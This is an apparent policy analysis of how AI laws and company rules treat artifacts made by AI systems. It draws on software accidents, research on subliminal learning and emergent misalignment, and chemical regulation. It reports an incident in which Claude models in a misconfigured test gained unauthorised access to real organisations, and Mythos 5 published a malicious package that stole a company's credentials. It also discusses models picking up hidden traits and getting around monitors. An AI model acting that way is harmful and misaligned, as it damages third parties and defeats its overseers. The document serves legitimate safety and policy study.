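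The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models, but the Commission would not treat it as one. Compute estimates may also be wrong by up to 30 percent. If a company reports 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a fine-tune of a 10²⁶ FLOP model, the true figure could be 3.9 × 10²⁵, which is more than a third of the original model's compute.

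Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) points out that deciding what counts as a "significant change" still requires a case-by-case assessment. The one-third test makes this easier for large modifications but is less useful for small ones, because compute measures the amount of training rather than its effect, and even a small fine-tune can change a model's behaviour considerably. SB 1047 would have let a state agency adjust its compute thresholds from 2027, which would have helped with outdated numbers but not with this problem.

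### One model, one fine-tune and one distilled copy

Suppose one company trains a general-purpose language model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A second company fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model on the original model's outputs. All three companies sell their models in every jurisdiction and are large enough for the laws to apply.

A model trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP is outside the American laws, which require more than that. If its developer then fine-tuned it with 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶, and SB 53 and SB 315 would cover the fine-tuned version but not the original. The table avoids this by assuming that the original was trained with just over 10²⁶ FLOP and cost just over $100 million.

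| Law | Original model | Fine-tune by a second company | Distilled copy by a third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered; duties on its developer | Covered as a derivative; duties only on the original developer | Probably not covered |
| SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act | Covered; duties on its developer | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Covered; duties on its developer | Unclear | Not covered, at a cost of about $1 million |
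| EU guidelines | Covered, with systemic-risk duties on its provider | No provider duties for the second company | Covered as a separate model; basic duties on the third company |

SB 1047 probably would not have covered a distilled copy of a covered model, because its definition of fine-tuning required adjusting the weights of a covered model or derivative. Training a new model on the original's answers leaves the original's weights unchanged. The bill might have applied if the smaller model began as a cut-down copy of those weights.

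The $1 million figure for the original RAISE Act assumes the same price per operation for both models. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1 million. At this price, the clause would have covered distilled models only above 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even the one law that named distillation would not have covered this copy.

The fine-tune used 1 percent of the original model's compute, far below the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines. It is also below 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that applies when the original figure is unknown, so the second company has no provider duties in either case. The distilled copy is most naturally treated as a new model. It took more than 10²³ FLOP and produces language, so it counts as a general-purpose model, but it is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The Commission leaves the teacher model's training out of the total but counts compute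 used to generate non-public training data, so the copy would pass 10²⁵ FLOP if producing the teacher's answers took another 9 × 10²⁴. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are great enough.

The third company has duties for a model that is probably weaker than the fine-tune, while the second company has none. Duties can also depend on who made the model. If the original provider had made either version, the Commission would appear to treat it as part of the original model, with systemic-risk duties.

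### When an AI system does the training

None of these thresholds depends on whether a person or an AI system ran the training, so the compute calculations stay the same. The duties also stay with people and organisations. The Illinois Act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, and an EU provider must be a natural or legal person, a public authority or a similar body. An AI system could not be the responsible developer under either definition.

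If a company tells its AI system to fine-tune a model, the company has presumably initiated the training, just as if an engineer had started it. Responsibility is less clear when a customer's instructions lead a developer's AI system to modify the developer's model. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in such cases. That would favour holding the developer responsible when the customer can only send requests and never holds the weights.

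An AI system might also train a model that nobody asked for. One could argue that the system's operator trained the model, since the operator ran the system and supplied the computers, or that no person initiated the training. The Illinois definition doesn't settle this. The EU definition also requires somebody to place the model on the market, so an unauthorised model on a company's server might have no provider until the company offered it to customers or used it in a process essential to one of its services.

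For now, the compute thresholds make this problem unlikely for the largest models. The Commission's method for estimating compute assumes that an H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) an hour at half capacity. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 chips a little over three weeks, and 10²⁶ takes 100,000 chips the same time. A company would probably notice that much computing. It might easily miss a small fine-tune or a modest distilled model, but these are the models least likely to pass a compute threshold.

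### Artifacts with no training compute

A renaming script, a scheduled restart job and a subagent made from a prompt involve no training, so they add nothing to any of these totals. The subagent may run on a frontier model whose developer already has duties, but starting the subagent creates no new ones, even if the parent agent gives it more permissions and less supervision than the model had before.

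SB 1047 came closest to covering subagents, because it counted copies of a covered model combined with other software as derivatives. A copy with a command line and new instructions could have qualified, but a script that only sent questions to the model over the internet probably would not have, because it would contain no copy.

The Illinois Act covers some of the harm indirectly. It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a model did this by writing a script that disabled a monitor, the Act would impose no requirements on the script itself. But the script would be evidence about the model, and the developer might have to address it under its framework. The Act excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute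 to the harm.

The EU has a separate rule for complete AI systems. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), someone who modifies a system or its application may become its provider if the result is high-risk. This test depends on risk and use rather than compute, but CERRE notes that the intended purpose of agentic systems can be hard to determine. The test also applies only to software that counts as an AI system, which may exclude an ordinary restart script.

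A company that used a 10²⁶ FLOP training threshold to decide which artifacts inherit safety requirements would almost certainly exempt all five that its AI system created. The spam classifier and distilled model would be far below the threshold, and the two scripts and the subagent would have no training compute.

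## Whether an artifact's kind predicts the harm it can do

Checking an artifact against a list of kinds takes less work than assessing its risk, and can replace that assessment if most dangerous artifacts are of the listed kinds. Otherwise, the list leaves out many dangerous artifacts, and the company may find out only when one of them does damage.

An artifact's kind can predict harm in two senses: how likely each artifact of that kind is to be dangerous, and what share of all dangerous artifacts are of that kind. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 scripts and 10 models in a year, and that 1 in 1,000 of the scripts and 1 in 10 of the models are dangerous. A model is then 100 times as likely to be dangerous as a script. But there are ten dangerous scripts and only one dangerous model, so a rule that covers models and exempts scripts misses ten of the eleven dangerous artifacts. These numbers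 are invented, and there seem to be no published figures for the real rates. The evidence consists of a few well-documented accidents involving ordinary programs, and experiments on how models acquire traits that their makers did not intend.

### Old trading code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of its own disused code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure back nine years (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

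Knight's order router split a customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg kept sending these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete.

- In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. The feature could still start, but it no longer had a working way to stop.
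- In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
- On August 1, customer orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg.

In response to 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

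Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but staff did not generally read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked new orders once the account passed it. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, so staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

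Power Peg was dangerous because it could send orders straight to the stock market, worked much faster than people could react, and had lost its only stopping mechanism. A rule that covered only models and agents would have exempted it, because it had learned nothing and had no goals to protect.

A risk rule could easily have missed it too. According to the SEC, Knight's own reviews never covered unused code on its servers, and an assessor who looked only at software in use would not have examined a feature Knight had abandoned in 2003. But it would have been easy to check that the code could still send orders and that nothing limited how many.

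Knight had another kind of warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight responded to such events with changes that would prevent only the exact problem from recurring. A company that adds one kind of artifact to its list after each accident may repeat this mistake. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

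### A small program that copied itself

The Morris worm did its damage with much less access. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on November 2, 1988. It spread between computers by exploiting flaws in common network software and guessing weak passwords. It didn't delete files, but so many copies ran at once that computers slowed down or crashed. It reached about 6,000 machines by the usual estimate, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time, though this was little better than a guess. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

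The court also explained that the worm got out of control because Morris badly underestimated how often it would check each computer for an existing copy. The worm made this check before copying itself. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely answer yes, so he programmed it to ignore one yes in seven. A computer that answered yes 700 times would therefore receive about 100 extra copies.

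Each copy stopped when somebody shut down its computer, and Morris had expected this to keep the number of copies low. A test on one isolated machine would have shown that the worm could be shut down, but on a network, other infected machines could infect the computer again after it restarted. A shutdown requirement for an artifact that copies itself means little unless it applies to all the copies together. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

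The worm contained no machine learning, and a list of models and agents would not have covered it or Power Peg. Both cases show that an ordinary program can be extremely harmful. But people wrote both programs, and both are famous because they went badly wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary programs cause such harm. The overwhelming majority of programs written in the same years did no comparable damage.

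### Traits that pass through number sequences

There is better evidence for treating models separately, because a model can acquire a trait from data in which nobody can see the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model (the *teacher*) a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model (the *student*) on them.

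In one experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred owls named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent before training. Control students, which trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference, showed no similar rise. Students of a teacher that gave harmful answers also gave them nearly 10 percent of the time, compared with under 1 percent for controls. The traits generally did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

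A simplified version of the mathematical explanation shows why the base model matters. Let *d* be the small change to the base model's parameters that gave the teacher its trait. The student starts from the unchanged parameters and learns to match the teacher's outputs on some data. Let J be a table of how much each output on those data changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J*d*. One small training step of size η changes the student's parameters by

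student's change ≈ η × Jᵀ J *d*

To find out whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together, parameter by parameter, and add up the results:

*d* · (student's change) ≈ η × |J*d*|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or does not move, whether the data are numbers, code or poems. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the result no longer follows. The argument covers only small steps and does not show how far the student moves, so experiments are needed to determine whether a trait transfers noticeably.

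Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently reproduced the main effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered sequences and compared it with a matched control. When the prompt gave Donald Trump as the teacher's favourite politician, a student based on Qwen named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control. But students named some animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured those animals, and Ministral showed almost no effect.

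Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish sequences produced by the teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50. A reviewer who looked through the training data would almost certainly have approved it.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments with Qwen, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the student seeing the same background instructions in testing as in training. One student named the wolf 50.4 percent of the time with matching instructions but only 12.9 percent without them, not much above the base model's 8.9 percent.

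In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the parameters, though in a much smaller model. They also varied how closely the teacher and student were related. The table shows how many runs produced a student with a stronger preference than any control, and how much the preference rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
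|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Models pass on traits much more strongly to close relatives than to distant ones, but some transfer between distantly related models is still possible. That transfer may almost disappear in larger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals didn't transfer in either direction between Qwen and another model, OLMo.

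These results support a rule based on *lineage*, meaning where an artifact's parameters and training data came from, more than a rule based on kind. In the running example, the repair subagent has the closest lineage because it runs on its parent's model, so it can share its parent's traits without a hidden signal. The distilled model is smaller than the system that taught it, so hidden transfer would probably be weak, but nobody filtered its training data, so it could still learn a bad habit from visible examples. The spam classifier has no close relationship with the AI system if it started from random parameters. If the system built the classifier from a copy of its own base model, the classifier's lineage would be much closer, even though its kind would be the same.

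A record of a model's lineage might have to include the models that scored its answers during training, as well as the model that wrote its training data. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model can also pass a trait to a student model through such scores, though only for some traits and students.

Inspection may also improve. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new tasks and presents a method that could identify and prevent the transfer without harming the student's performance. Tang and colleagues found that in their small models, the frequencies of the numbers alone reproduced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer, so software can look for at least some of the signal there. Most of this research concerns models' favourite animals, and a method that detects those preferences may not detect a tendency to resist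 shutdown.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A fine-tune can also acquire a trait that its starting model didn't have. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. When they asked the model about other subjects, its answers sometimes included recommendations of violence or claims that AI should enslave humanity. On eight questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

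The researchers had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance.

Two control groups helped to identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code seems to have caused misalignment only when writing it amounted to deceiving the user. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a similar contrast in other fields. Training GPT-4o on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, while training it on good advice about the same subjects did not.

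Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tried to reproduce it in 12 open models, twice each. They compared each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on bad medical advice made all 12 misaligned, although some of the test questions were about safety and harm, which is close to what the models had learned in training.

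Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score is the increase in a bad behaviour as a share of the increase that was possible:

score = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives people in half of the tests before fine-tuning and in three quarters afterwards scores 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero. The model with the highest score also got worse at ordinary tasks, so its score may be partly due to a loss of ability.

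Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. These findings may be compatible, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues studied had 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation came mostly from models several times that size.

Other researchers doubt the effect is as robust as it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on odd but harmless data, such as unusual aesthetic preferences, and counted 4.5 to 5.9 percent of the coherent answers as misaligned, about the rate others have reported for models fine-tuned on insecure code. Either harmless data can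 also cause misalignment, or the usual measure sometimes counts merely strange answers as misaligned.

### What this means for exempting small fine-tunes

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples in 43 training steps. If an example averages 500 tokens, fine-tuning even the largest model took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below any compute threshold in the laws on derived models. A company that exempted small fine-tunes would have exempted every misaligned model in the study.

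Even within one dataset, the amount of training data does not reliably predict how much harm a model can do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5 percent of the harmful examples produced misaligned answers up to 60 percent of the time, while training on a different 5 percent produced them only 20 percent of the time.

Removing the exemption, however, would extend the requirements to many harmless models. Most companies fine-tune on material they believe is correct, and the control models trained on good answers hardly changed. Developers can also reduce the danger during training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learning to write insecure code had mastered an average of 93 percent of the task before broad misalignment appeared, so stopping early often avoided it. This did not work for medical advice, where the misalignment appeared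 much sooner. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

Suppressing a model's misalignment does not necessarily remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which three methods of suppression reduced misalignment, but some still appeared in response to particular prompts, including harmless ones. A company that tested the treated model without those prompts would have passed it.

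A company could instead exempt a small fine-tune after comparing its behaviour with the original model's. The comparison would have to cover more than the usual eight questions. In Domingues and colleagues' study, eight models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those questions, but their average discrimination score rose by 0.18.

Some fine-tuned models would not need even that. A spam classifier that can output only one number cannot give violent advice, however training changed its parameters. It could still misclassify emails, but an ordinary accuracy test would detect that. Its limited output is a better reason to exempt it than the small amount of training it received.

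### The package that Mythos 5 published

People wrote Knight's code and the Morris worm, and the fine-tuning experiments measured answers rather than damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is more relevant. It describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open.

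In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 created a malicious software package and published it in a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before the registry's security software removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company. The package took the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems.

| Incident | Model | Harm done by a created artifact | Harm done by the agent directly |
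|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opus 4.7 | None reported | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| 2 | Mythos 5 | Ran on 15 outside systems and took one company's credentials | Used the credentials to reach more of that company's systems |
| 3 | Internal research model | None reported | Broke into one company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real |

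Anthropic considers the first incident the most serious, and no created artifact played a reported part in it. People had started the agents involved, so the safety requirements already applied to them directly, and the incident does not show that agents are the kind of artifact to worry about. An inheritance requirement would have made a difference only to the package, which was ordinary software, so a rule covering only models and agents would have exempted it.

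The package also shows the risk of letting an AI system assess its own creations. Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and never reconsidered. Any risk rating it gave the package after that would have been low. It also couldn't have named the victim, because it didn't know that the security company existed. A check that held back anything the system tried to publish outside the test would have stopped the package without anyone having to predict who would install it.

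This is Anthropic's own account, and when it disclosed the incident it was still discussing an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The models also ran without the monitoring and filters used in Anthropic's public products, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. The incident shows that an AI-made package can do harm outside a laboratory, but not how often this would happen in normal use.

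### Features that predict harm better than labels

An artifact's access is the best-supported predictor of the harm it can do. Power Peg could trade on the stock market, the worm could get into other people's computers, and the Mythos 5 package ran wherever somebody installed it. All three count as ordinary programs, but so does the renaming script, which can reach only one folder.

Copying let the worm and the package do damage on machines their makers had never chosen, and it made both harder to withdraw. Removing a package from a registry does not remove it from computers that have already installed it.

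Persistence matters mainly when combined with access. Knight's old code sat unused for nine years and did no harm until somebody switched it on, but by then nobody was maintaining it. An artifact deserves more attention than its label would justify if it outlasts its task, keeps its permissions and has no tested way to stop it.

Lineage is a useful predictor only for models and for agents that run on them. The experiments are good evidence that closely related models can share hidden traits, but they haven't linked those traits to any damage in the outside world. A company could easily record lineage when its AI system trains a model, so it is worth recording even on this evidence.

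An artifact's label can help predict the harm it could do. For example, "agent" is a rough indicator of access and autonomy, because an agent usually has some access and acts without waiting for each instruction. Once a company knows an artifact's permissions, the label probably adds little to that prediction. It can still help the company choose checks that are likely to work, since reading the code is often enough for a short script, but nobody can yet rule out a hidden trait by reading a model's parameters.

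Defenders of category rules can also define categories by these features, as the combined rule's catch-all does with permissions. A category such as "anything published outside the company" would have covered the Mythos 5 package. The evidence therefore counts only against lists limited to models and agents.

All of this evidence comes from three incidents, each known because something went wrong, and an AI system made only one of the three artifacts. Anthropic's 141,006 runs can't be used to calculate a rate of harm either, because that figure is the number of tests, not the number of artifacts the models made during them. A company could collect better evidence by recording the kind, permissions, copies, lifetime and lineage of everything its AI system makes, including artifacts that never cause trouble, and comparing those records with later incidents. No developer appears to have published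 such records.

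## How costly each rule is to apply: evidence from chemical regulation

Features such as access, copying and lineage help to predict harm only if somebody checks them, which takes time. Supporters of category rules say their rules are easier to apply, because reading a label takes little effort while a risk assessment needs evidence and skilled people. Chemical regulation is a good test of this claim, because regulators have far more substances than they could ever assess individually. They have spent decades deciding whether to treat substances one at a time, in groups or by assessed risk.

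### Quantity, hazard and risk in REACH

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, took effect in 2007 and uses all three approaches.

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data about it. The company must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies had until 2018 to register substances that were already on the market, and they registered more than 20,000.

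A substance qualifies for the *Candidate List* based on its hazard, for example if it can cause cancer or damage fertility, or if it persists in the environment and builds up in living things. Nobody has to show that people are exposed to a harmful amount. Suppliers must then tell business customers when a product contains more than 0.1 percent of the substance. By 2025, after 17 years, the list had about 250 entries. A shorter list, with about 60 entries, is more restrictive. After a set date, companies may not use a substance on it without permission, which requires showing that they control the risk or that the benefits outweigh it. As with the presumption described earlier, the ban holds until an applicant justifies a use.

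Restrictions under REACH depend on assessed risk. A national authority or ECHA has to show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment then has nine months to examine the danger and the exposure, and its Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) has twelve months to examine costs and alternatives.

The whole procedure takes much longer. The best figures are for PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals that break down extremely slowly. Restricting a single PFAS takes five years on average, according to *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), the European Court of Auditors' audit of how well the EU protects people from these chemicals.

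| Part of REACH | What somebody has to establish | Counts and durations |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | How many tonnes a company makes or imports | More than 20,000 substances by 2018 |
| Candidate List | That the substance has a listed hazard | About 250 entries by 2025 |
| Restriction | That the risk is unacceptable, given uses, costs and alternatives | Five years on average for one PFAS |

Registration covered about 80 times as many substances as the Candidate List, so the simplest trigger seems to require the least work from the regulator. But companies did most of the work of registration, and a registration is a file of data and does not mean the substance has been found safe.

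A quantity trigger also misses substances that are dangerous in small amounts. Boursorama's *La Commission européenne sommée de "désamorcer" les dangers des PFAS* reports that most PFAS are unregistered, either because companies make or import less than a tonne a year or because the substances are polymers, which are exempt. The auditors concluded that the EU's principle of "no data, no market" had remained largely theoretical for PFAS. A training-compute trigger in AI law similarly misses systems that are dangerous but took little compute to train.

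Hazard can also be slow to assess. According to G4Food's *UE nu a reușit să limiteze substanțele chimice toxice „eterne”*, the auditors found that assessing the hazards of one PFAS takes six years on average, longer than the restriction procedure. Leaving exposure out of an assessment saves little time when nobody has the basic toxicity data. A company could face the same difficulty with a distilled model, because judging the model by its capabilities alone, without forecasting who will use it, still requires a reliable test of those capabilities.

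### The American record on existing chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 required the regulator to build the case against each substance. According to an article on Mondaq, the law let more than 62,000 existing substances stay in use and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no clear mandate to review them. The EPA could order companies to test a substance only after finding that the substance might present an unreasonable risk. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished and What Comes Next*, this finding often required the same information the agency wanted from the tests.

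Asbestos was the best-known failure. In 1989, after a decade of work, the EPA issued a rule that would have banned most asbestos products in stages. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The court didn't dispute that asbestos is dangerous, but it held that the EPA had not done enough analysis to justify a ban. The statute required the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, and the agency had compared a ban with doing nothing without properly working through the options in between, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. It had also not adequately considered whether the substitutes might be harmful.

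After this, the EPA was unlikely to be able to restrict a less notorious chemical. It had to show, at its own expense, that a substance was dangerous and that every milder rule would fail, and the substance stayed on sale in the meantime.

Congress reformed the law in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement, told the EPA to judge risk without considering cost, and set deadlines. The EPA has three years to finish a risk evaluation, and can extend this by six months. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it has two more years to issue a final rule, with extensions of up to two years.

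The EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*, a status list updated on October 22, 2026, covers 38 chemicals. The agency has finished risk evaluations for 22 of them and issued final rules for five.

| Review began | Chemicals | Final evaluations | Finished within three and a half years | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 22 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
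| October 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2023 | 5 | 0 | Not yet due | 0 |

Only the evaluation of methylene chloride, a solvent, met the deadline, in June 2020. The EPA issued the five final rules between seven and eight years after the reviews began. It finished its evaluation of HBCD, a flame retardant, in September 2020, and six years later its list shows no proposed rule. Even a finished evaluation may need more work. The EPA added a supplement on 1,4-dioxane nearly four years after the original evaluation, and published new draft calculations on formaldehyde a year after its final evaluation.

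At 22 evaluations in just under ten years, the EPA would need nearly 28,000 years to evaluate 62,000 substances. Nobody expects it to, because many of them are no longer in production or matter very little. But since the EPA can't assess them all, somebody has to choose which ones to assess, using a criterion that takes less work to apply than a full assessment.

Assessment may not have to be this slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had missed most of its TSCA deadlines since 2016, partly because of poor workforce planning (*EPA Chemical Reviews*, 2023). Better staffing would have helped, but probably not enough to increase the number of evaluations from a few a year to thousands.

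Lawsuits add to the delay and can come from either side. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that the rules on methylene chloride and one type of asbestos were awaiting decisions from the same appeals court that overturned the 1989 ban. A different court had sent back the EPA's rule on decaBDE, another flame retardant, because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated. An assessor who expects a challenge therefore needs good evidence for exempting something as well as for covering it. The firm also counted fourteen chemicals for which the EPA still had to propose rules.

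Delay can undo one benefit of a single assessor, which is that companies face the same rule everywhere. According to Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA’s Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026), companies generally prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, but the EPA missed a deadline for blocking state rules, which left states free to regulate more than a dozen of the chemicals.

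### Fourteen classes of flame retardant

One way to save work is to assess similar substances together. In 2015, health and consumer groups asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban all additive organohalogen flame retardants from four kinds of household product, including children's products and upholstered furniture. These compounds contain carbon bonded to a halogen, usually chlorine or bromine, and can escape from a material because they are mixed into it but not chemically bound to it. In 2017, the commission voted three to two to begin work on a ban, and asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to assess the chemicals as a class.

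*A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants*, the 2019 report by the Academies' committee, identified 161 of these chemicals and concluded that their hazards could not be assessed as a single class. All of them contain a halogen and slow fires, but they share no chemical structure or predicted biological activity that would justify assessing them together. The committee therefore used structure and predicted activity to sort them into 14 subclasses, such as polyhalogenated organophosphates and polyhalogenated diphenyl ethers.

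For each subclass, the committee proposed roughly these steps:

1. Survey the existing studies of its members and of close chemical relatives.
2. If some members have good data, check whether the results agree.
3. If they agree, apply the conclusion to members that nobody has tested.
4. If they conflict, look for an explanation, and divide the subclass or assess its members separately where necessary.
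5. If there are too few data, run new tests on selected members or accept that no conclusion is possible yet.

The saving depends on how often step 3 works. Suppose assessing one chemical costs *a*, assessing a subclass costs three times as much, and a share *q* of the 161 chemicals still needs individual work:

cost of assessing by subclass = 14 × 3*a* + *q* × 161*a*

If *q* is 10 percent, the total is about 58*a*, compared with 161*a* for assessing every chemical separately. The multiple of three is invented, but with it, grouping gives a lower total unless about three quarters or more of the chemicals need individual assessments. The committee advised making subclasses as broad as the science allowed, because very narrow ones would lose most of the benefit.

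The CPSC's staff adopted the subclass approach and began gathering data on toxicity, use and exposure. Ten years after the petition, the commission had not issued a ban. Grouping chemicals reduces the number of assessments, but each one still needs data, staff and a decision.

The EPA's work on phthalates, which manufacturers use mainly to soften plastic, is another example. The agency started reviewing seven of them in December 2019. It analysed their combined effects together, which makes sense because people are exposed to several at once, but five of the reviews still took six years, finishing in December 2025.

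An AI company could use the committee's method on the artifacts its AI systems create. The class "script" is about as uninformative as "organohalogen flame retardant", because it includes both the renaming script and the restart script. With smaller classes, such as scripts that can write to only one folder or scripts that can start machines, a reviewer could apply one conclusion to many artifacts.

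### One restriction for ten thousand PFAS

In January 2023, national authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed a single restriction on a much larger group, PFAS. The proposal defines PFAS by their structure. With a few exceptions, a substance counts if it contains at least one carbon atom of a certain fully fluorinated type. A chemist can usually apply this definition by looking at the molecule's formula. According to AIHA (2026), an association of occupational health specialists, the definition covers more than 10,000 substances, including PFAS that nobody has made yet, so that manufacturers can't replace a restricted one with a close relative.

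The first scientific reason to regulate PFAS as one group is their persistence. PFAS differ in toxicity, and many have hardly been studied, but whatever a company releases will remain for a very long time and be difficult to remove. If later research finds that a particular PFAS is harmful, stopping production won't remove what is already in the soil and water. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also argues that there are so many PFAS that regulating them individually or in small groups is impractical and does not protect people adequately.

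The auditors estimate that manufacturers make and use more than 1,400 PFAS. If each hazard assessment took six years and regulators ran 50 at a time, they would need about 168 years to assess them all, not counting the time needed for restrictions.

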